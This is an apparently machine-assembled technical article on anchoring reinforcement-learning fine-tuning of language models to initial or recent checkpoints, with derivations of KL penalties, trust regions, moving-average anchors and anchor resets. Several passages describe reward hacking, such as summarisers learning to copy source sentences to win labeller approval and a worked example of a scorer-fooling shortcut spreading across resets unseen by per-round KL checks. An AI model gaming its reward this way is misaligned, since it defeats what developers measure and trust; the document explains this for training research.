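# Anchoring fine-tuning to the initial model or to recent checkpoints

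## What an anchor is and what it is for

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or operate software. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the probability of each next token (a word or piece of a word). Every behaviour depends on the same weights, so training for one purpose can unintentionally alter other behaviour. Many training recipes therefore keep a copy of the model and penalise or limit departure from it. This copy is the anchor, usually called the reference model in papers. It may be the initial model, as it was when the fine-tuning stage began, or a later version. The choice matters a lot over a long run, because an anchor that is updated along with the model restrains it differently from one that stays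 fixed.

### One round of training

Most anchoring methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own output. The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In each round, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, a scorer rates them, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The next round starts from the new weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. In mathematics or programming, it can be a program that checks the answer. Either way, the score is a proxy reward, which only approximates what the designers want.

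Whether a score is good depends on what it is compared with. GRPO, a widely used method, samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts at a problem score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct one gets an "advantage" of about +1.7 and the others get about −0.6. These advantages set the direction and strength of the update.

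Generating text is slow, so practical systems make several updates from each batch of responses. The weights change during those updates, but the responses still come from an older version of the model. Some systems widen this gap by generating and training on separate hardware. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large language model of that name, describes sending new weights to the generating machines only after a set number of updates. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) allows responses up to two training steps old.

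Several versions of one model can exist at once: the frozen initial model, the sampling policy, which generated the responses now in use, and the current policy, which the optimiser is changing. Some recipes add a moving average, a copy whose weights shift a small fraction of the way towards the current weights at each update. All of these are identical at the start. After a thousand rounds, the sampling policy is about one round behind the current policy, and the initial model is a thousand rounds behind.

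### Measuring departure from the anchor

Nearly all anchoring methods measure departure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or with some cheaper stand-in for a divergence of that kind. For two distributions P and Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

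If the anchor answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question half the time, and the trained policy answers "yes" 90 per cent of the time, then KL(policy ‖ anchor) is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. KL(anchor ‖ policy) is about 0.51 nats. Because the two values differ, KL is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

The asymmetry affects which changes the penalty discourages most. Lambert's *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, explains that the usual penalty puts the policy first and is large where the policy often does something that the anchor rarely does. The penalty for dropping a behaviour is much smaller. If the anchor answers "no" half the time and the policy never does, the penalty is only 0.69 nats. If the policy raises an answer from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, the penalty is 1.61 nats, and it grows without limit as the anchor's probability for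 that answer approaches zero. The penalty is therefore better at preventing strange new behaviour than at preserving all the old behaviour.

A real prompt has too many possible responses to sum over, so training code estimates the divergence from samples. It samples responses from the policy, computes the log-probability of each under both models, and averages the differences. In the example, each "yes" contributes +0.59 and each "no" contributes −1.61, so the average over nine "yes" responses and one "no" is again 0.37.

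The standard objective combines this quantity with the reward:

maximise  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(policy ‖ anchor),

where r(x, y) is the proxy reward for response y to prompt x, E denotes the average over prompts and the policy's own responses, and β is the penalty coefficient. A larger β holds the model closer to the anchor. Suppose "yes" earns a reward of 1 and "no" earns 0. Staying at the anchor's 50 per cent yields 0.5. Moving to 90 per cent yields 0.9 − 0.37β, which is 0.86 when β is 0.1 and only 0.16 when β is 2, so in the second case the move is a loss.

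If the 90 per cent policy becomes the new anchor, its penalty falls to zero, and moving to 99 per cent brings a penalty of 0.07 nats. The original anchor would give a penalty of 0.64 nats at 99 per cent. A moving anchor penalises only the change since its last update, and the penalties for the two moves, 0.37 and 0.07 nats, add up to only 0.44, less than the original anchor's penalty for the whole change.

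### Staying near behaviour that already works

One purpose of an anchor is to preserve qualities that the reward leaves out. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) fine-tuned a small network that had learned to continue melodies from 30,000 songs. The network's tunes wandered, and 63 per cent of its notes belonged to excessively repeated runs. The reward was based on rules of music theory, which describe a good melody only in part, so the training objective also included the probabilities from a fixed copy of the pretrained network. Excessive repetition almost disappeared, and listeners preferred the new melodies to the old.

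The team also trained a network on the rules alone. On average, the fixed copy assigned that network's notes a probability of about 0.026, roughly what random choice among the 38 available actions would produce, so the network had kept hardly anything it had learned from the songs. The anchored versions scored higher on this measure throughout three million training steps.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the same idea to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Their reward model was trained on human comparisons of text from the original model, so its scores were reliable only for roughly similar text. The penalty kept the policy close to such text and also encouraged variety. In the style experiments it helped define the task as well, because the labellers judged only whether a continuation was, say, positive and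 happy, and the team relied on the anchor for coherence. A run without the penalty produced text like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". On the sentiment task, people preferred continuations from the model trained with the penalty to the original model's 88 per cent of the time.

An accident in the same project shows the limits of this protection. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward, but the penalty still pulled the model towards natural language. The labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt. The anchor kept the text grammatical but did not prevent the change in content. A simple calculation makes this less surprising. If a policy confines itself to a class of responses that the anchor produces with probability p, the divergence is log(1/p).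 The sentiment experiments aimed for a divergence of 10 nats, which allows a policy to produce only a kind of response that the initial model gave once in 22,000 responses.

### Keeping each update within reach of its data

An anchor's other purpose is to keep the current policy close to the one that generated the data, so that the data can still be used to estimate the current policy's performance. Suppose the sampling policy answers "yes" 99 times in 100, and a batch of 100 responses contains one "no". If a few updates raise the probability of "no" to 50 per cent, any estimate from that batch must count the one "no" fifty times, so half the estimate depends on a single sample. The remedy is to stop updating well before that point and continue with a newly generated batch.

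Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, put the argument in exact form, extending a bound that Kakade and Langford had proved in 2002. An estimate from the old policy's data matches the true performance, in value and in slope, at the old policy itself. It becomes less reliable as the new policy moves away. The authors proved that

true performance ≥ estimate − C · (largest KL between old and new policy),

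where the maximum is over all situations the policy might face. Maximise the right-hand side in each round and performance can never fall. The trouble is the size of C, which equals 4εγ/(1 − γ)². Here ε is the largest advantage of any action and γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward that arrives one step later. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, C comes to 39,600, and a penalty that heavy permits only minute steps. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces it with a fixed cap on the average KL per update. Such a cap is called a trust region.

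TRPO needs fairly elaborate computation. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, a substitute that needs less. Its clipping rule removes the incentive to push a sampled action's probability beyond a set ratio to its probability under the sampling policy. After each round, the current policy becomes the next sampling policy. The paper compared methods on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping averaged up to 0.82, and a KL penalty towards the previous policy averaged between 0.62 and 0.74, depending on its settings. With no limit, the average was −0.39, though only one task, "half cheetah", made it negative.

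The problem is worse for language models, because a response may run to thousands of tokens and small shifts compound along it. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derived a version of the bound for this case, in which the error term grows with roughly the square of the response length. Experiments also indicate that some limit is necessary. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), GRPO collapsed on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems when the researchers removed the limit. They kept training stable over 500 steps without a stored copy, using a rule that skips tokens of extreme probability under the current policy. So this second job requires some limit on updates, and an anchor is the most common way to impose one, but not the only way.

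### Which copy does which job

Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) point out in *OR Else* that a clipping rule does not bound cumulative drift, because it starts from a new sampling policy in every round. A penalty towards the initial model also does not ensure that a particular update stays close to the policy that sampled its batch. GRPO usually uses both. The objective in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), for example, clips against the parameters from just before the update and adds a KL penalty towards the initial ones.

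Many recent recipes keep only the first of those two terms. According to the Mellum2 report, large open reinforcement learning systems have converged on omitting the penalty towards the model produced by supervised training. In the 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert gives two reasons: checkable rewards are harder to exploit than reward models, and drift from the sampling policy is the first thing to break training in long tasks with many tool calls. The second reason concerns stability, which leaves open how much of the original behaviour survives.

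Other designs lie between a frozen anchor and one that changes with every batch. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, penalise departure from a moving average of the model. OAPL, the method in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), uses one lagging copy of the model both to generate the data and to anchor the penalty, and updates that copy at fixed intervals. In an anchor reset, developers replace the anchor with the current model at a time they choose. With a self-teacher, the model instead learns to match the outputs of a copy of itself, often one with extra information in its prompt.

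| Family of methods | Copy it uses | When the copy moves | How it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty towards the start (Sequence Tutor, early RLHF) | Initial model | Never | Penalty |
| Trust-region methods (TRPO, PPO, clipping in GRPO) | Sampling policy | Every round | Limit |
| Lagged anchor (OAPL) | Sampling policy, kept for many updates | At fixed intervals | Penalty |
| Moving-average anchor | Average of past weights | Slightly, at each update | Penalty |
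| Anchor reset | Snapshot of the current policy | At chosen moments | Penalty |
| Self-teacher | Earlier, averaged or current copy | Varies from never to every update | Training target |

### How to judge an anchor

The most direct measure is cumulative drift, the total distance between the current model and the initial one. Developers can track it if they have kept the initial weights, even if those weights are not the anchor. A model has to change to learn, so drift is not a fault in itself. Lambert's lecture includes a run on a 7-billion-parameter model in which β was zero throughout. Over about a million responses, the reward climbed while the divergence from the initial model rose and then fluctuated, which Lambert considers a healthy curve.

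The second outcome, reward hacking, means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not improve, or that harm, what it was meant to measure. Ziegler and colleagues saw a mild case even with their anchor in place. Their summarising models learned to copy, and 98 per cent of the sentences in their summaries of news articles came whole from the source. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 84 per cent of the time, probably because they could check accuracy quickly by looking for copied sentences. The models needed to move only slightly from the initial model to exploit that shortcut.

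The last of these is retention, the share of the initial model's abilities and behaviour that remains after fine-tuning. GLM-5's developers trained the model in successive stages with different goals, and in the stage for agent tasks they discarded tokens whose probability had moved too far from the sampling policy's. They still saw a risk that each stage would erode skills from earlier ones, so they added a final stage that used the finished models from earlier stages as teachers to recover what had been lost.

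## Calculating how far each anchor lets the model move

The same penalty coefficient can keep a model almost unchanged or let it change completely, depending on which copy is the anchor. Simple algebra gives the size of the difference if we assume that the model can set the probability of every response independently and that each round of training finds the best policy its objective allows. Real training meets neither condition, but the idealised case shows where the model would end up under each anchor if training went on long enough.

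### Where a fixed anchor stops the model

Take a single prompt, and write π₀(y) for the initial model's probability of response y and π(y) for the trained policy's. Written out in full, the standard objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the probabilities π(y) must sum to 1. *Learning When to Think* (2026), a paper on reasoning in models that handle images, sets out the solution line by line. A Lagrange multiplier μ enforces the sum. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

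r(y) − β · ( log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ) + μ = 0.

Since β and μ are the same for every response, log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must equal r(y)/β plus a constant. The optimum is therefore

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,  with Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ).

The partition function Z only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the result is often written without it as π* ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β), where ∝ means "proportional to".

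The best policy is a re-weighted version of the initial model. If one response scores 1 point more than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of exp(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Two responses with equal rewards keep the same relative odds they had under the initial model. A response that the initial model could never produce stays impossible, because any policy that used it would incur an infinite penalty (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*).

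A second proof, in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), also gives the cost of missing the optimum. For any policy π,

β · log Z − J(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The right-hand side is zero only when π equals π*, so the optimum is unique. It is also multiplied by β, so when the penalty is weak, moving the rest of the way to the optimum improves the objective very little. With β at 0.1, a policy 0.5 nats from its optimum loses only 0.05 of a reward point.

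Now suppose that 1 per cent of the initial model's responses are of one type, perhaps a shortcut that fools the scorer. These responses get a reward of 1, all others get 0, and β is 1. Training raises the odds of the shortcut from 1 to 99 to 2.7 to 99, a probability of about 2.7 per cent. The policy is then only 0.01 nats from the initial model, and it stays there however long training continues, because any further rise would add more penalty than reward.

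### Moving the anchor to each new optimum

Suppose instead that developers make this optimum the new anchor and train again with the same reward and the same β. The formula applies as before, with the new anchor in place of π₀:

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ · exp(2r/β).

Each further round multiplies by exp(r/β) once more, so after k rounds

π_k ∝ π₀ · exp(k·r/β).

This is exactly the optimum under a fixed anchor with coefficient β/k. For example, ten rounds at β = 1 reach the same optimum as a single fixed anchor at β = 0.1. Shu and colleagues prove this equivalence, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives it for anchor resets.

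In the example, each round multiplies the odds of the shortcut by 2.7:

| Rounds completed | Probability of the shortcut | KL from the initial model (nats) | KL from that round's anchor (nats) | Equivalent fixed β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 60% | 2.1 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 92% | 3.9 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 99.55% | 4.6 | 0.003 | 0.1 |

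A developer who monitored only the KL from the current anchor would see nothing alarming, because it never exceeds 0.12 nats and is almost zero by the tenth round. The ten values add up to 0.49 nats, but the policy's KL from the initial model has reached 4.6 nats.

Being rare in the initial model does little to stop a type of response from becoming common. If a type with initial probability p earns one point more than the rest, it reaches 50 per cent after β · log((1 − p)/p) rounds. With β = 1, that is 4.6 rounds for the 1 per cent shortcut and 13.8 rounds for one that the initial model takes once in a million responses. The rewards need not be all-or-nothing for this kind of growth. Shu and colleagues show that if every response of one type outscores every other response by at least γ, the odds of that type grow by a factor of at least exp(γ/β) per round.

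They also show that the average proxy reward always rises along this path, at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the current policy. The distance from the initial model rises too, and both stop growing only when all the responses the model still gives have the same score. Cumulative drift therefore has a ceiling of log(1/p), where p is the initial model's probability of giving one of the top-scoring responses. In the example, the ceiling is log 100, or 4.6 nats. It can be far higher for long responses. If only one response has the top score, and the initial model gives each of its 500 tokens a probability of 1/2, the ceiling is 347 nats.

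Rewards often differ from one stage of training to the next. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) derives the final policy for a model trained on easy, then medium, then hard examples, with the anchor reset after each stage. The rewards add up, so the final policy is proportional to π₀ · exp((r₁ + r₂ + r₃)/β). A reset does not undo anything the model has learned. If a faulty scorer in the first stage gives one type of response an undeserved point, and later scorers neither reward nor penalize that type, then at β = 1 its odds stay 2.7 times too high for the rest of the run. A fixed anchor at the initial model would pull the odds back down once the faulty reward was gone.

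Ackermann and colleagues compared the β/k equivalence with real training. One run used β = 0.3 and reset its anchor every 200 steps, and another kept the initial model as its anchor with β = 0.06, a fifth of that value. The two runs should have reached about the same proxy reward by step 1,200, and they roughly did. But a separate "gold" reward model, which stood in for true quality, scored the run with resets significantly higher, and in the same project resets beat every fixed β that the team tried. If both runs had reached the shared optimum, they would have been the same policy and had the same gold score, so at least one of them had not reached it. The algebra correctly predicted the proxy reward, but it could not predict which of several policies with that reward would result from training.

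### How small updates add up

Trust regions and clipping rules limit each update, and a run in which every update is tiny may look safe. Whether the total is also small depends on the directions of the updates. For a small change δ in the weights, the standard approximation, which Zhang and Ba also use, is

KL ≈ ½ · δᵀFδ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the output probabilities react to each change in the weights. Because δ appears twice, a step that is twice as long produces four times the divergence.

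Suppose each update moves the policy by 0.0001 nats. If 100 updates all point the same way, the total change is 100 times as long as one step, and the divergence is 100² · 0.0001 = 1 nat. If their directions are independent, the cross terms average out to zero, the squared lengths add, and the divergence is 100 · 0.0001 = 0.01 nats. If every second update reverses the one before, the divergence is zero. The limit on each update is the same in all three cases. The ten rounds in the earlier example fit the first case because they all favour the same responses, and their final divergence was more than nine times the sum of the divergences from each round.

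Real updates appear to be partly aligned. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to the path of each weight during reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In their main experiment, R² (the share of variation that the line accounts for) was above 0.7 for over 70 per cent of the weights. The log-probabilities of individual tokens also followed nearly straight paths. The pattern held in 13 settings, with models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the researchers concluded that later updates increasingly reinforce directions set early on. Part of the fit is expected by chance, because even a random walk has an average R² a little above 0.4 when fitted against time. But the reinforcement learning values clustered near 0.8, while supervised fine-tuning of the same base model gave values around 0.4.

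Individual updates can still be mostly noise, as Wang and colleagues found them to be. Over a long run, a weak common direction is enough. If a share s of each update's divergence comes from a component common to all of them, and the rest is independent, n updates of size ε produce a total of about

ε · ( s·n² + (1 − s)·n ).

Let s be 1 per cent and ε again 0.0001 nats. After 100 updates the total drift is 0.02 nats, and half of it comes from noise. After 1,000 updates it is 1.1 nats, and 1.0 of that comes from the common component. Someone who judges by a short trial run can therefore underestimate the drift in a long one.

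### A moving average slows the drift

An anchor that is a moving average of the weights trails behind the current model, so the penalty never drops to zero as it does at a reset. Zhang and Ba analyse it through the lag, which is the difference between the current weights and the average. Their result is easiest to follow along one direction in the space of weights. Assume that the reward gradient g along that direction stays constant, and so does the curvature λ, the sensitivity of the output probabilities to movement along it. The learning rate is α, and η is the fraction of the old average kept at each update. Then

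new weights = weights + αg − αβλ · lag,

new average = η · average + (1 − η) · weights.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the lag equation:

new lag = (η − αβλ) · lag + αg.

The lag grows until one update leaves it unchanged, which happens when it equals αg/(1 − η + αβλ). Putting that value into the equation for the weights gives the distance they still move at every update:

αg · (1 − η)/(1 − η + αβλ).

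Without a penalty, the weights would move αg per step. A moving-average anchor multiplies this speed by (1 − η)/(1 − η + αβλ), and the weights keep drifting at the reduced speed for as long as the gradient lasts. A fixed anchor is the case η = 1, where this factor is zero and the weights stop at a distance of g/(βλ) from the initial model.

The table below compares the two for η = 0.99. Distances are in units of αg, the length of one unpenalised update.

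| αβλ | Lasting speed with the moving average | Distance after 10,000 updates, moving average | Distance after 10,000 updates, fixed anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91% | about 9,100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50% | about 5,000 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9% | about 920 | 10 |

A slower average restrains the model more. Zhang and Ba recommend η = 0.99 and updating the average every ten training steps, roughly equivalent to η = 0.999 at every step. When αβλ is 0.01, this lowers the lasting speed from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent.

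Raising β has a similar effect, but raising it too far makes training unstable. The factor η − αβλ in the lag equation determines how the lag approaches its final value, and Zhang and Ba derive three regimes from it, using the largest curvature in any direction. When αβλ is at most η, the lag settles smoothly. Between η and 1 + η, each correction overshoots, so the lag oscillates as it settles. Above 1 + η, the oscillations grow and training becomes unstable. The boundaries are 0.99 and 1.99 for η = 0.99, and 1 and 2 for a fixed anchor, so averaging makes almost no difference to stability.

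These limits also set a minimum speed. At αβλ = η, the strongest penalty that causes no oscillation, the model moves in the direction of greatest curvature at exactly 1 − η of its unpenalised speed, or 1 per cent when η is 0.99. In a direction with a hundredth of that curvature, the same β leaves the model about half its unpenalised speed. The penalty is weaker there because each step changes the outputs less, but thousands of steps in one direction can still change them a great deal.

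A similar calculation works for probabilities. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier form of moving anchor for small games, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the weights. Suppose training reaches the optimum in each round, and the anchor then moves a fraction m of the way towards it. The anchor gains a factor of exp(m·r/β) per round, compared with exp(r/β) for a full re-centring. With m = 0.01, the shortcut from the earlier example still reaches 60 per cent, but after about 400 rounds instead of 5. Averaging log-probabilities for every situation is impractical in a neural network, so Maidment and colleagues average the weights, as Zhang and Ba do. The two kinds of average agree closely only while the lag is small.

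### Combining a fixed anchor with a recent one

The common pairing of a penalty towards the initial model with a limit on each update can be idealised as two KL penalties. Let β be the coefficient for the initial model π₀ and c the coefficient for the policy π_t from the round before. Each round then maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − c · KL(π ‖ π_t).

The same derivation as before gives

π_{t+1} ∝ π₀^(β/(β+c)) · π_t^(c/(β+c)) · exp( r/(β+c) ).

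The formula becomes clearer when rewritten in terms of π*, the optimum under the fixed anchor alone. Since π* ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β), it reduces to

π_{t+1} ∝ (π*)^(β/(β+c)) · (π_t)^(c/(β+c)).

Each new policy is a weighted blend of the destination, π*, and the previous policy. Each round multiplies the remaining gap, measured in log-odds, by c/(β+c). The destination depends on the penalty towards the initial model but not on c, so the penalty towards the last policy affects only how fast the policy approaches π*.

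With β = 1 and c = 9, the factor is 0.9. The shortcut rises from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent in the first round and 1.9 per cent by the tenth, then approaches a limit of 2.7 per cent. Increasing c to 99 makes the rise roughly ten times slower but doesn't change the limit. Setting β to zero removes the limit, and the odds of the shortcut then grow by a factor of exp(1/c) in every round, as in ordinary re-centring with c in place of β.

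The formula comes from work on games. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call the method magnetic mirror descent and the fixed anchor a magnet. They proved that, in the notation used here, each round multiplies the divergence between the solution and the current policy by at most c/(β+c). Learning in a game is harder than learning with a fixed reward because each player's payoffs change as the other learns, so their theorem also requires small enough steps. The theorem needs the magnet because a simple version of the method without one can cycle forever or diverge.

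*NashDreamer* (2026), a paper on games with hidden information, reports that a fixed magnet, or anchor, of constant strength keeps the final policy some distance from the true solution of the game. There are also no known convergence results for switching to a new magnet or gradually weakening the old one. Resetting the fixed anchor partway through a run therefore gives up the convergence guarantee and changes the policy that training was heading toward.

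GRPO with a KL penalty is a rough version of this scheme, in which clipping against the sampling policy plays the role of c. Recipes that drop the penalty and keep the clipping correspond to β = 0. The two can be hard to tell apart early in training, because a weak penalty towards the initial model does very little until the policy is already far from it. With β = 0.1 and c = 1, the first round brings the shortcut to 2.4 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent with no fixed anchor. After ten rounds, the figures are 82 and 99.5 per cent.

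### What the formulas leave out

Real training stops after a limited number of updates, usually before it reaches the optimum for its anchor, so ten resets in practice may move the model much less than ten ideal rounds. The exact update is also hard to compute. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a re-centring method used to train the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models. A few samples per prompt are not enough to estimate the partition function Z reliably, so the practical version uses the mean reward in place of β · log Z. For the 1 per cent shortcut with β = 0.1, the mean reward is only 0.01, while β · log Z is 0.54. The paper shows that the substitution acts as an additional penalty on large changes in probability, which makes the updates more cautious when the mean reward is low.

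Sampling also slows the model's movement. In the algebra, every well-rewarded response becomes more likely, including those that never appear in a batch, but the optimiser learns only from the responses it has. If a model takes a shortcut in 1 per cent of its responses and training samples 16 responses to the prompt, there is an 85 per cent chance that none of them contains the shortcut. Shu and colleagues point out that more passes over the same samples cannot add the missing responses. Limited sampling delays useful discoveries as much as harmful ones. The protection does not last, because sampling a shortcut even once can make the next one more likely.

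The choice of anchor affects how errors accumulate. Suppose that imperfect optimisation shifts the log-odds of some response by a small amount e in the same direction every round. With re-centring, each round starts with the errors from earlier rounds, so the shift after k rounds is k·e. With an additional penalty towards the initial model, the existing shift is multiplied by c/(β+c) before each new error is added, so it levels off at e · (β+c)/β, or 10e for β = 1 and c = 9. A fixed anchor therefore limits accumulated errors as well as movement towards higher reward.

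The least realistic assumption is that the model can adjust each response independently. Under the formulas, the distribution of responses to a prompt stays exactly as it was initially if all the responses earn the same reward or if the prompt never appears in training. But a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on mathematics problems can change how it writes letters. The penalty doesn't measure this change unless the training code computes it on letter-writing prompts too. A model can therefore have a small measured divergence from its anchor and still have lost abilities that the training prompts never exercised.

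## Setting a penalty towards the initial model

Training can be expected to approach the optimum π₀ · exp(r/β) only if the code computes the penalty's gradient correctly, and often it does not. Depending on a line or two of code, the same β can hold the model near its anchor, have no effect, or push the model away. The anchor itself has to be chosen before the penalty is implemented.

### Pretrained or demonstration-tuned

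Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, developers usually add supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example responses to prompts. The model from either before or after supervised fine-tuning can serve as the anchor. According to Lambert, developers most often use the one from after.

Suppose the pretrained model answers a question directly in one of 1,000 responses and goes off topic in the rest, while the demonstration-tuned model always answers directly. If training starts from the demonstration-tuned model but uses the pretrained model as the anchor, a policy that always answers directly has a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.69 reward points. Unless the reward favours direct answers by more than that, training will largely undo what the demonstrations taught. Using the demonstration-tuned model as the anchor removes the penalty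 on direct answers, but it also penalises changes that would correct that model's faults.

Ziegler and colleagues saw this in their summarising models. The ones that learned to copy had started from pretrained GPT-2. Starting from a model already trained on human-written summaries, and anchoring to it, cut the share of copied sentences from 98 to 30 per cent on news and from 71 to 6 per cent on Reddit posts. But that starting model paraphrased badly. The researchers judged 8 of its 30 Reddit summaries accurate before reinforcement learning and 11 after, compared with 26 for the copying model. Labellers preferred the copying model at least about three-quarters of the time.

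An anchor also cannot restore what demonstration tuning has already damaged. The developers of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, repaired drops in performance on public language benchmarks by adding next-token training on pretraining text to the reinforcement learning objective. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), also compared starting models trained for one or two passes over the demonstrations, with various amounts of pretraining text mixed in. A 10 per cent mix stood out slightly, but the final ratings seemed to depend little on the starting model.

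The prompt format also affects which behaviour the penalty preserves. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 43 per cent on a set of mathematics problems with plain prompts and 26 per cent on the same problems in chat format. A developer who trains in chat format therefore anchors to the weaker behaviour.

### In the reward or in the loss

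Ziegler and colleagues subtracted the penalty from the reward, so that the optimiser worked with

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

The log-ratio is treated as a constant here, like the score, so it is not differentiated. GRPO instead adds the penalty to the loss and differentiates the penalty directly.

Subtracting the KL penalty from the reward and adding it to the loss produce different gradients. The policy affects the KL divergence by determining which responses are sampled and by supplying the probabilities in each response's log-ratio. The correct gradient includes both effects, but subtracting the penalty from the reward captures only the first, and adding it to the loss captures only the second. Whether the missing part matters depends on the formula used to estimate the divergence.

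The placement of the penalty also matters because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. This rescales a penalty in the reward, while a penalty in the loss keeps the weight set by β. Suppose four responses to a prompt are all correct and have penalties of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. If the penalty is in the reward, these are the only differences within the group, and the scaling turns them into advantages from +1.3 to −1.3. A β one hundred times smaller would give the same advantages.

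When responses come from an older version of the policy, a penalty in the reward has an advantage over one in the loss, because the reward's correction for stale data also applies to the penalty. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that a penalty in the loss needs its own correction, which implementations commonly omit.

### Whole responses or single tokens

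A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the log-ratio for the whole response is a sum of token log-ratios ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … The gradient of the sequence-level KL, the divergence between distributions over whole responses, is the average of

Σ_t ( ρ_t + ρ_{t+1} + … + ρ_T ) · ∇ log π(y_t | earlier tokens).

Each token's penalty includes the divergence from that token to the end of the response, because an early token determines which contexts come later. If one opening word tends to lead into text that the anchor would hardly ever produce, making that word rarer reduces the later divergence. The penalty excludes earlier log-ratios because a token cannot influence what came before it.

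The token-level version keeps only ρ_t in the bracket. For a three-token response with log-ratios of 0.1, 0 and 2.0, the sequence-level penalties are 2.1, 2.0 and 2.0, and the token-level penalties are 0.1, 0 and 2.0. A penalty applied at each token can still be sequence-level. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which each token receives its own penalty and the last one also receives the reward model's score. If the optimiser then credits each token with all the rewards that follow, the penalty is sequence-level again.

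In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) regard the token-level gradient as partial at best. Zhang and Ba still recommend it for reasoning models, because these models' responses are long and their rewards reliable. Noise is one plausible reason that length matters. If token log-ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum over 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 10. At β = 0.05, that adds noise with a standard deviation of half a reward point to the first token's penalty. In Zhang and Ba's tests on questions that require a search engine, a recipe with a sequence-level penalty averaged 10.6 per cent and ordinary GRPO averaged 31.2 per cent. The two recipes differ in more than the penalty, though, and Shah and colleagues got their best results on mathematics with a sequence-level penalty.

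### Estimating the divergence from samples

Training code usually relies on one of three estimators that John Schulman described in an online note. With w = π₀(y)/π(y) for a sampled response or token y, they are

k1 = −log w,  k2 = ½ · (log w)²,  k3 = w − 1 − log w.

In the earlier example, the anchor answers "yes" half the time and the policy does so 90 per cent of the time. The true divergence is 0.368 nats, and its slope with respect to the log-odds of "yes" is 0.198. Because the slope is positive, reducing the penalty makes "yes" less likely, which moves the policy back towards the anchor.

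| Estimator | Value for a "yes" | Value for a "no" | Average (true value 0.368) | Slope if in the loss (true slope 0.198) | Slope if in the reward (true slope 0.198) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.198 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.198 | −0.101 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.400 | −0.202 |

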